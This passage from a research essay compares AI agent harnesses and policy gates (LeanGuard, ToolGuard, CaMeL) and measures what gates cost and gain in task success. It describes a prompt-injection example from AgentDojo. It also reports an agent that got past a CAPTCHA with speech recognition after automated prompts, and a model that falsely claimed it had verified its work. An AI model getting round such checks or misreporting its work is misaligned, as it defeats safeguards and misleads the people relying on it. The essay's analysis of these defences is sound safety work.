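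But Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so it isn't a gate in the strict sense. People presumably wrote the limits, while learned software helps to decide whether a path would break them. This makes practical sense because a collision check has to predict whether a cyclist is about to swerve, while a payment gate only has to compare two numbers.

This makes the check less independent than it sounds. In the 2025 description, the component that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them. If that is still true, a cyclist the model fails to detect might be missing from both the plan and the check. Learning can therefore displace a written limit by taking over how it is applied, even if its wording stays the same.

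Safety limits also can't determine how the car should drive. In one of Waymo's examples, a vehicle is on fire and the lane beside it is clear. Driving past would presumably satisfy a check based on physics and traffic law, and the suggestion to turn round comes from the learned model.

The chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies driving software to carmakers, has kept more of the older approach. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes independent safety checks on Alpamayo, its learned driving model. Nvidia's DRIVE AV platform runs Alpamayo in an end-to-end system for complex situations, alongside a second system with its own safety-certified perception and planning. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts.

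This looks much like Sha's Simplex architecture, which pairs a system that engineers can certify with one that they can't. Because the certified system has its own perception, it may detect a cyclist whom Alpamayo misses. It also has to drive reasonably well, so building it takes far more engineering than writing a list of limits.

### Why Waymo's lead doesn't settle the question

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, up from well over 100 million in December 2025. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it served 14 cities by September. That month it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to official data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, and *Waymo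 Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) calls the company the clear leader in the United States.

Waymo is ahead of Tesla and its other American rivals in driverless rides, and it checks its learned driver separately. This is good evidence that such a check doesn't prevent a company from competing, but much weaker evidence that the check is why Waymo leads.

Waymo also started in 2009, long before most of its competitors. It has remote staff, recently secured $5 billion in debt financing, and uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Any of these differences could account for much of Waymo's lead. A fair test would run the same cars with and without the validation layer, in simulation for safety, and count the crashes. Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could presumably do this.

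The closest evidence to a direct comparison is a statement by Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software. He told Axios that end-to-end systems alone don't meet Waymo's safety standard at the scale of its operations. This deserves some weight because Waymo has tried them, but Thirumalai gave no figures, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its head start.

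The remark about scale is plausible in any case. Suppose a learned driver makes one serious error every 10 million miles. A company that drives 1 million miles a year would expect one such error in ten years, and might believe its cars were safe. A company that drives 3 million miles a week would expect about 16 a year. A check that seems pointless in a pilot project could be essential for a large fleet, so companies that drop theirs early may need one later.

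### Do stronger models need less harness?

Researchers can change the written software around a coding agent's model, called the harness, while keeping the model the same. Nobody outside Waymo can do this with its cars. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared two harnesses, using ten models from the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek families with each. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full product with many built-in tools.

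On 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's lead over the simple harness fell from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the newer and stronger Qwen3.7-Max, as we would expect from the bitter lesson. But the change depends on roughly ten tasks, since the lead fell from about 18 tasks to 8.

Older results on a similar test point the same way. Switching from the simple harness to one called OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points, but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 5.5. The stronger model had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because OpenHands also fixed a smaller share of its failures (16%, compared with 29% for the weaker model).

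The pattern was less consistent with DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped the weakest model, helped the mid-strength ones more, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use a complicated harness and a very strong one hardly needs it.

The trend reversed on harder work. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an entire program from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode on this benchmark. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with the simple harness and 51.7 with OpenCode, a gain more than three times as large as on the bug fixes. Hu and colleagues think models may have had special training on bug-fixing tasks, which would also reduce their need for help there. It seems that written structure goes out of date on familiar tasks, while new structure becomes useful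 on tasks earlier models couldn't attempt.

A second study makes it hard to rank harnesses at all. In *Finding the Right Fit* (October 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands but only 19 in PI, a very lean harness. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands. For four of the five models, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and didn't isolate the effect of any single component, so some of these differences may be luck.

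Their case studies help explain the results. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra often avoids this because it sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI. This is a small example of the model taking over a job from the harness.

### Competence and limits inside a harness

Neither study tested whether stronger models can do without safety limits. Hu and colleagues deliberately left out permission modules, which they class with other "external constraints". Their results concern the parts that help an agent do its job, such as file-editing tools, planning lists and helper agents.

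Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, make a similar distinction. They divide a harness into six responsibilities: what the model observes, what stays in its context, how the loop runs, which actions are available, how the system stores its state, and verification and governance. They report that developers are increasingly training planning, tool use, verification and error recovery into the models themselves, but they don't include permissions in that list.

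We can sort the parts of a harness by whether anyone would still want them if the model never made a mistake.

| Part of the harness | Why it is there | What a stronger model changes |
|---|---|---|
| File-editing tools and specialised helper agents | To help the agent do the job | They matter less on routine bug fixes but still add 4 to 6 points on ProgramBench |
| Compressing the agent's history | To fit a long job into the model's memory | It already costs two strong models 4 to 5 points on ProgramBench |
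| Time limits on commands | To recover from hung commands | GPT-6 Astra often sets its own |
| Human approval before deleting files | To catch mistakes | The need falls if the mistakes become rarer |
| A $5,000 daily payment limit | To cap the loss from any cause, including fraud | The company may raise the limit but will probably keep one |
| The airline's 24-hour cancellation rule | To carry out the airline's own policy | Nothing |

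The approval rule is a difficult example for people who defend gates. It is a limit, but it exists because the model might delete the wrong file, so it makes up for a lack of competence, as a planning list does. The record of learning beating hand-written knowledge therefore applies to limits like this one, and companies will have good reason to relax them as models improve.

However, they will need different evidence to do it safely, because both harness studies measure task success, not how often an agent deletes the wrong file.

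A model's own assurance isn't enough either. Li and colleagues examined 45 tasks that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had failed, and in 35 of them the model reported at the end that it had verified every requirement. Training may well improve this, but for now a company that lets such a model check its own compliance would often get a confident wrong answer.

The same study contains a clear example of a limit conflicting with a score. GPT-6 Astra was researching coffee makers online when it met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, and those runs scored zero. The third automatically told the model twice to continue the task. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, got past it and received full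 marks.

The model had apparently learned some restraint without any rule in the harness, which counts in favour of learned limits. But two routine messages overcame that restraint, and the benchmark rewarded the result. Li and colleagues warn against choosing training examples by score alone, since many companies would prefer the agent that stopped and asked. If developers trained on these scores anyway, the next model would learn to solve the CAPTCHA without stopping.

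## What gates cost and gain in task success

An airline will probably want its 24-hour cancellation rule however good its model becomes, but it still needs to know how many legitimate customers lose out when a gate enforces the rule. Several research groups measured this in 2026. One gate raised an agent's success by 15 percentage points, while another left agents unable to complete any finance tasks. The agents' permissions and tasks explain more of that difference than the design of the gates does.

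### Two kinds of test

Many of the measurements use τ²-bench, the source of the airline desk. It also simulates a retailer with 1,000 orders and a telecom company whose customers have phone trouble. A language model plays the customer. In the telecom tasks, the customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode. The agent can't use them, so it has to talk the customer through the repair.

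Barres and colleagues score a task mainly by its end state, for example whether the database holds the right entries or the phone works again. A forbidden refund therefore usually fails the task, and a gate that blocks it gives the agent another chance to succeed. The scores are noisy, partly because the simulated customers make mistakes. In the retail tasks of the benchmark's first version, the simulated customer had an error rate of 40%, including 12% critical errors.

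The other kind of test adds an attacker. In *prompt injection*, someone gives the agent instructions that its owner wouldn't want it to follow. In one task from AgentDojo, a test that several of these studies use, the user asks the agent to look at Dora's website and send her feedback, but the page contains a message telling AI assistants to send a link to somebody else first. This is an indirect attack; in a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent.

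AgentDojo has 97 harmless tasks in office software, chat, banking and travel, and 35 goals for attackers. DTap, a newer test, covers 14 kinds of application and both types of attack. Researchers report how many attacks succeed and how many harmless tasks the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

### A full written policy for customer service

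LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, uses Lean, a programming language in which people can also prove theorems about their programs. Its policies contain three kinds of rule:

- A *permit* puts an action in an allowed class. The gate denies any action without one.
- A *requirement* is a condition that must also hold, such as the customer's consent.
- A *prohibition* blocks an action whatever the other rules allow.

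For a proposed call *c*, let the *p*s be the permits that apply to it, the *r*s the requirements and the *f*s the prohibitions. The gate then decides as follows:

allow(*c*) ⇔ (*p*₁ ∨ *p*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*r*₁ ∧ *r*₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬*f*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₂ ∧ …) ∧ no errors

The gate allows an action only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and the gate was able to evaluate the rules. If the agent tries to cancel Ana's booking before asking her, the gate blocks the cancellation because the requirement for consent fails, even though the cancellation tool has a permit, the booking is hers, and she made it last night.

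The "no errors" condition makes the gate fail-closed. Without it, a rule such as "not already flown" might evaluate to true when the flight record is missing, because nothing contradicts it.

Rules can also refer to past actions. A policy can require the agent to look up a reservation before changing it, or to modify an order at most once, even if the first attempt got no response.

Sankar and colleagues prove that every call the gate allows satisfies the policy as their logic defines it. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything during a customer's conversation. The theorem doesn't cover the step that turns the conversation into a record of Ana's consent. In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate model handled this step and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

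The 45 rules were tested on 278 tasks with five compact Qwen models, each running every task once per condition. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it, they made none, as the theorem implies. The true count without the gate may be higher because nobody could check consent afterward.

Task success was 72.7% without the gate. It fell to 68.9% when the gate only reported that the call hadn't run, and to 70.9% when the gate also identified the broken rule and gave a hint. Chance could easily produce the 1.8-point drop, but probably not the 3.8-point one. With hints, success fell 7.9 points at the retail company and rose about 2.5 points at each of the other two companies.

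The strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 77.7% without the gate, 75.9% with bare refusals and 71.2% when refusals came with hints. Most of the gap between the two gated versions probably comes from chance differences between conversations, not from the hints confusing the model. With hints, the model failed 43 tasks that it solved with bare refusals, but in 35 of those failures it never had a call refused, so it saw no hints.

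In the earlier break-even case, where a completed task earns $10, losing 1.8 points of success costs 18 cents a task. The gate prevented a forbidden call in at least 2% of conversations, so it pays for itself if such a call does more than about $9 of damage on average. Real customers are probably less troublesome than the benchmark's. If they provoked a tenth as many forbidden calls and the gate cost just as much, the break-even damage would be about $90 per call, still less than the price of many airline tickets.

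### The same gate without permission to change anything

On DTap, Sankar and colleagues used the gate far more strictly. Agents could read public data and the customer's own records, but they had no authority to change anything and no way to obtain it. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect attacks, but benign task success also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

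The average hides very different results in the seven fields they tested:

| Field | Benign success, no gate | Benign success, gate | Direct attacks, no gate | Direct attacks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
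| Files on a computer | 22.2% | 3.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |

DTap's telecom tasks rarely require the agent to change anything, so the gate stopped nearly all the attacks without measurably reducing task success. Finance and travel tasks involve trading and booking, so a gate that blocked those actions would make the agent useless in those domains.

Sankar and colleagues also worked out why agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks that they had completed without the gate. In 992 medical cases, the gate blocked the patient's registration, and in another 810 cases the task needed a change the agent wasn't authorized to make. These two causes account for 94% of the losses. Other checks caused 103 more, and in the remaining 13 the gate never intervened.

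So the drop to 12.5% mostly reflects how many permissions people withheld, including some the agents need to do their jobs, such as permission to trade. The perfect protection against direct attacks in travel and finance also mostly reflects these restrictions, and would probably weaken once the agents got the permissions they need. The telecom result is more useful because it shows that a company can lock down an agent that only looks things up with almost no loss in task success.

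### Four small gates on the airline desk

A gate can also raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline desk and found that 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced no error message. In these failures, the agent made a change the policy forbids, the booking system accepted it, and the conversation looked fine. Winikoff's late cancellation was a mistake of this kind.

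Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks in ordinary code, without proofs. Each check looks at the proposed call and the database, then either lets the call run or refuses it with a reason. Unlike LeanGuard, these checks let a call through if they crash. With the checks in place, GPT-4o-mini's success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost exactly the same in a second experiment with three times as many runs.

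The agent also became more consistent. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini solved 26% of the tasks on all five tries, up from 8% without them. Consistency should matter more to an airline than the average success rate, because each customer gets only one try.

The gain came mostly from tasks where a gate refused something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be due to chance. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a gate on the same airline. In one of the tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 solved it in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them.

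Reddy and colleagues then checked each refusal against the correct solution. They counted a refusal as right if the correct solution also avoided that call. The audit included a fifth gate that they had left out of the main test:

| What the gate checks | Refusals | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The booking is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 100% |
| The agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
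| Baggage changes follow the allowance | 42 | 5% |
| Basic economy rules (left out of the main test) | 18 | 83% |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 100% |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain in task success, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the agent was supposed to make, even though the same people wrote both gates in code from the same policy. A deterministic gate repeats a mistake in its rule every time the rule applies, so each rule needs an audit before anyone relies on it.

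Task success also rose with the gates for a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2. This evidence is weaker because nobody repeated the experiment, and the true gain could plausibly be close to zero. But the gates blocked calls in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so it still attempted calls that the gates' rules forbid.

Gates didn't help in retail, where the retailer's tools already reject many forbidden changes. When Reddy and colleagues added gates, GPT-4o-mini's successes fell from 40 in 64 runs to 37. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected second attempts. On another test of tool use, their gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

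There are other reasons for caution. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the tasks they had available while writing the gates, and they didn't check whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work as well. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points instead of 12.4 on eight tasks picked because they involve this kind of mistake.

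### What determines the cost

A simple formula accounts for much of this variation. The change in task success is roughly

Δ = *vq* − *n*(1 − *r*)

Here *v* is the share of tasks in which the gate stops a forbidden action that would have spoiled the result, and *q* is the chance that the agent then finishes the task properly. In the other term, which covers legitimate work, *n* is the share of tasks in which the agent would have succeeded by using an action that the gate refuses, and *r* is the chance that it still succeeds after the refusal.

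In the DTap finance tasks, *n* was 86.7%, which was every task the agents could do, and *r* was zero because they had no way to get authority to trade. In the telecom tasks, *n* was close to zero. GPT-4o-mini often broke the rules on the airline desk, so *v* was large there. In retail, the tools had already reduced *v*.

Suppose 30% of an agent's successful tasks end in a refund, the agent tends to issue refunds without asking, and the gate blocks any refund the customer hasn't consented to. If the agent responds to the block by asking for consent in 95% of those cases, it loses 1.5% of its successes. If it can't tell why the refund was blocked and recovers only half the time, it loses 15%.

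*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) shows both sides of the formula in airline customer service. It separates tasks where the customer wants something forbidden from tasks where the customer is entitled to a change. The agent was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that newer ones have replaced.

| Setup | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Permitted changes completed | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
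| No gate | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard, a gate in fixed code | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| A model checks each change | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% |
| A model guides each step | 97.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% |

The fixed gate raised the agent's success on forbidden requests by 10 points but halved its success on permitted changes, so its overall effect depends on the mix of requests. At these rates, it breaks even when 32% of tasks are permitted changes. On the benchmark, where they make up 52%, the gate lowered overall success by 6.5 points. If they made up 90% of an airline's traffic, it would lower success by about 19 points. Benchmarks in which many customers try to cheat will therefore make a gate like this look better than it is in ordinary use.

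Explaining a refusal should raise *r*, and it did slightly in Sankar and colleagues' experiment. Agents met the missing condition and completed the action 5.5% of the time after a bare refusal, and 9.1% of the time after a refusal that included the rule and a hint. These rates are low partly because many of the refused actions shouldn't have happened. Of 1,613 refusals, only 735 were for actions that needed different details, an earlier step or the customer's consent. Many of the others blocked attempts to operate the customer's phone or to repeat something the agent had already done.

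Explanations also reduced repeated attempts at blocked actions. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without explanations, and 144 blocked calls for 104 different actions with them. But an explanation can help an agent get around the rule. If Tom's agent learns from the gate's explanation that flights on basic economy tickets can't be changed, the obvious next idea is to upgrade the ticket.

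Telling the agent what to do *before* it acts seems to work much better. The guide in the last row of the table turns the policy into a flow chart, tracks each request's progress, and gives the agent the next step each time the customer speaks. In telecom, where repairs must follow a fixed order, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.4% to 86.6%, while a model that only checked changes reached 40.6%.

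The guide had the best task success in this comparison, but its written structure comes without a guarantee, so it isn't strictly a gate. A language model decides whether each step is complete, which costs about $0.40 per conversation, and an agent can get a blocked change through by immediately repeating it.

An agent may be able to have both verifiable rules and high task success. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave Qwen3-235B procurement projects whose steps had to be done in order and usually only once. With only the conversation to go on, the model completed 38% of the projects without a mistake. An accurate checklist raised this only to 55%, because the model sometimes repeated steps already marked as done. Direct instructions at each turn raised it to 84%, and adding a gate that refused out-of-order steps raised it to 98%. Most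 of the improvement came without enforcement, but only the gate could rule out the remaining violations. When the model reasoned before each reply, the difference between instructions alone and instructions with a gate was no longer significant.

Zhang and colleagues also built such a gate for the airline desk. It raised the same model's success from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the policy, since *v* was already close to zero. On a different test, where the agent had to recognise from free text when to act, the smaller model did worse with a gate than with no help. That gate relied on a judgement by the agent's own model, which was sometimes wrong, and those errors add to *n* just as the faulty baggage rule did.

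### CaMeL: redesigning the whole agent

All these gates leave the agent free to change its mind as it learns more. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes that freedom away to protect against prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague:

1. A planning model sees only the request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the email.
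2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and can apply security rules before each tool call, such as a ban on sending private data to outsiders.

An instruction that an attacker has hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program. The weakness is that the planning model has to decide everything before anyone has read the notes. If the notes contain the line "the final figures are in the attached spreadsheet", an ordinary agent opens the spreadsheet, but CaMeL can do so only if the program allowed for that.

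*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Later tests by other groups found much larger losses in task success. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate on harmless tasks from 63.5% to 30.0% and the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for a system that keeps the ordinary agent loop and still stops most attacks.

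Some of the difference may come from the setup. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that the planning model has to know the exact format of each tool's output in advance, which ordinary tool descriptions often leave out. Both they and CaMeL's inventors had to add this information before CaMeL worked reasonably well. A small model like GPT-4o-mini is also likely to write worse programs than a large one.

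Peters-Gill and colleagues then measured how much CaMeL lowered task success for five models on a test about industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four others. Success fell by 21.6 points on average. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the other three must have lost about 27 on average. They switched off all the security rules, so the loss comes entirely from the redesign. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data.

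CaMeL can also make an agent slower and more expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan must allow for everything that might appear. The models generated about 456,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with CaMeL and 13,000 without it.

If a completed task is worth $10, a 13.4-point drop in the success rate costs an average of $1.34 per task. If one task in 1,000 would otherwise end in harm, as in the break-even case, CaMeL is worth using only if the average loss it prevents on each harmful task is more than $1,340. CaMeL could make sense for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can move money, but it's hard to justify for one that books meeting rooms.

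### Stronger models

None of these experiments used Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models of late 2026. Results for earlier models suggest that gates help less as models improve, because better models break fewer rules. In Kang and colleagues' study, the model that checked each change raised the share of airline tasks solved on all four tries by 12 points for GPT-5.4, but by only 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started from a much higher score.

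Recent models can still break a rule they have been told. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cases designed to provoke forbidden actions. With the policy in its instructions, the model still carried out forbidden calls in 14.8% of cases. When other language models were used as the check, between 10.5% and 16.6% of forbidden calls got through. These cases are much harder than ordinary traffic, so they don't give a value for *p*.

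As models improve, they write better plans and so lose fewer completed tasks when they use CaMeL, but they also resist more attacks without it. On an extended version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. Against these attacks, CaMeL would have made GPT-5.5 complete fewer tasks without making it more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to the model succeeded against every frontier model tested.

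## Whether the dangerous actions can be written as rules

A gate can stop only what somebody has described. The airline's cancellation rules are easy to describe because they refer to a booking time, a ticket class and a few other database entries. Many dangerous actions are harder to describe. Even a gate that applies its rule perfectly can fail to prevent harm if the tool is too general for anyone to predict its effects, if several permitted steps add up to harm, if the gate has false information, or if the rule itself is wrong.

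### Tools that can do almost anything

The airline's cancellation tool does one thing, so the gate only has to check which reservation it will cancel. Most coding agents depend on a command line, which lets a user or agent type instructions for a computer to carry out. Those instructions can be whole programs, and no general method can predict what every program will do.

Suppose a company had a perfect checker that could examine any program and tell whether it would delete the customer database. A programmer could then write this one:

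1. Run the checker on this very program.
2. If the answer is "it deletes the database", stop without deleting anything.
3. If the answer is "it doesn't", delete the database.

Both answers are wrong, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Real gates don't have to be perfect, because a fail-closed gate can refuse every command it can't analyse. But it will then refuse a lot of ordinary work. A list of forbidden commands has the opposite weakness, because it allows harmful commands that aren't on the list. If the gate blocks the delete command, an agent clearing disk space can still destroy a file's contents by replacing it with an empty file.

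Restricting what the computer can reach usually works better than restricting which commands the agent can run. If an agent works on a copy of the files, on a machine with no network connection, it can run any program and the worst likely result is a ruined copy. The rule then has to cover only what the machine can reach, which is a short list. This stops working when the job needs something outside the machine, such as a live database or a website, as a lot of valuable work does.

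### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose a hospital lets an agent prescribe medicines, and its gate refuses any prescription for more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day, a common maximum for adults. On Monday the agent prescribes a patient a painkiller that provides 3 grams a day. On Tuesday it prescribes the same patient a cold remedy that provides another 3 grams a day. The gate allows both, and the patient takes 6 grams a day, which can damage the liver.

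The hospital can fix this the way a company enforces a daily payment limit, by adding up the ingredient across all of a patient's prescriptions. But when two different drugs interact, there is usually no common unit to add up, so the hospital needs a table of dangerous combinations. For 1,000 drugs, the table would have to cover 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and researchers have presumably studied very few of the sets of three.

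Even a gate with a log can miss a known sequence if several agents carry out one step each and every agent has a separate log. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI has tried to address this in its public rulebook, where it now instructs its models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. People understand that instruction immediately, but most of the difficulty in turning it into a condition on tool calls would be defining "indirectly".

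### False facts

A fraudster posing as one of a company's suppliers sends it new bank details, and a clerk enters them in the ledger. The next day, the company's payment agent proposes to pay that supplier $4,000. The gate checks that the account matches the ledger, that the supplier has an unpaid invoice, and that the day's total stays under $5,000. All three checks pass, so the money goes to the fraudster, even though the proof that the agent never pays out more than $5,000 a day is still correct.

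The fail-closed rule doesn't help here, because the gate isn't missing any information. Medical records can mislead in a similar way, since "no known allergies" may mean either that the patient has none or that nobody asked. The company could require a clerk to phone the supplier, using the number already on file, before changing any bank details. That would stop this fraud, but the gate's reliability would then depend on a phone call.

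### Rules that don't match what people meant

Suppose the same hospital is worried about addiction and limits every opioid prescription to seven days. Engineers can easily verify that the gate enforces this limit. Then a patient dying of cancer who lives three hours away needs a month's supply, and the gate blocks the prescription. The hospital adds an exception for cancer, but the next patient is dying of heart failure. It widens the exception to palliative care, care for people whose illness can't be cured. Now the gate depends on a doctor's decision about who counts as a palliative patient.

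When a rule is too strict, at least somebody complains. A rule that is too loose, like the airline's rule on upgrades, doesn't cause any refusals, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the losses appear in the accounts.

### The dispute over Dickson's critique

All four problems are worse when a rule concerns the physical world, as Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The essay criticises the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier one by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Both would require proof that an action, such as synthesising a piece of DNA, is safe before a machine could take it.

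Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the same computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

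Many of the harms people fear from AI are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a human body together over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed data about the body at the start of the simulation, and a team at Google took years to map one cubic millimetre of brain. Even with a finished proof about a DNA machine, a buyer couldn't easily check that the machine in the laboratory was the one in the proof.

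Dickson already expected AI to get better at proving things. The objection is mainly about models and specifications, so the rapid progress of machine proof since then doesn't answer it.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, if a model correctly predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can use that limit in a proof without knowing the actual temperature. Ammann calls this kind of model a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that can happen and possibly for some things that can't. The water-tank shield relied on such a model, which allowed for any inflow from 1 to 2 litres per second.

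For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus can't infect people, and nobody has to simulate a body. Ammann accepts that this check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Dickson points out that DNA can do harm in ways other than as a virus, and a rule about viruses entering cells wouldn't cover those.

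Ammann was also answering Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks the biology is far out of reach. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likens what such proofs need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls the agenda "vaporware" and finds it absurd to claim that sound and informative overapproximations are feasible. It is easy to make a model sound if it doesn't have to be informative. For example, a model can correctly predict that a patient's temperature will stay below a million degrees, but a doctor can't use that prediction. For very complicated systems, the only defensible limits may also be too loose to be useful.

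Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method works, but advanced AI in general when explaining why it matters. Ammann's reply partly avoids this by naming domains where the method doesn't fit, including chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds makes a weaker objection that nobody with a real guarantee would need to monitor the system while it runs. But the guarantee depends on the model of the world being right, and monitoring is how the operators would find out that it's wrong.

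Hatfield-Dodds would like to see a demonstration project, which ARIA's cancelled call might have produced.

Omohundro gives a simpler answer about DNA in another comment on the same post. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would make only those, so the gate would need no biological knowledge. That rule is as clear as a payment limit. The board would still make the difficult decisions, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for its approval. This is much more modest than the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, in which the gate would estimate the risk of each new sequence.

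Dickson's critique applies much less to gates like these. Dickson accepts that formal verification can rule out bugs in software, and an airline refund takes place entirely in software. Proving that the gate prevents a refund when it blocks the call doesn't require a model of the customer's body or mind.

### Which domains suit rules

Rules work best when the dangerous action is itself an entry in a computer system, and less well when the harm comes later or depends on how particular people react. The table ranks some domains from best fit to worst, though the order of the middle rows is quite uncertain.

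| Domain | What people can write as a rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Daily limits and approved payees | Fraud that uses an approved payee |
| Prescriptions | Maximum doses, recorded allergies, known interactions | Unrecorded allergies and patients who need an exception |
| Power grids and supply chains | Limits on load, voltage and stock | Failures that the model doesn't include |
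| DNA synthesis | A list of approved sequences | Whether a new sequence is safe |
| Writing and running software | Which files, machines and websites the agent can reach | What a program does with them |
| Open-ended research | Budgets, materials and access to equipment | Whether a discovery is dangerous |
| Persuasion | Banned topics and a duty to disclose that the speaker is an AI | Whether a message misleads the person who reads it |

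Power grids rank fairly high even though they depend on what people do. Ammann explains that individual behaviour is a problem for this method unless it averages out over large numbers. Suppose each of a million households has a 5% chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. Nobody can predict what one household will do, but if they all act independently, their total demand will almost always be between 98.7 and 101.3 megawatts. The grid's model also has to account for events like half-time in a cup final, when households don't act independently because many people turn on their kettles at once.

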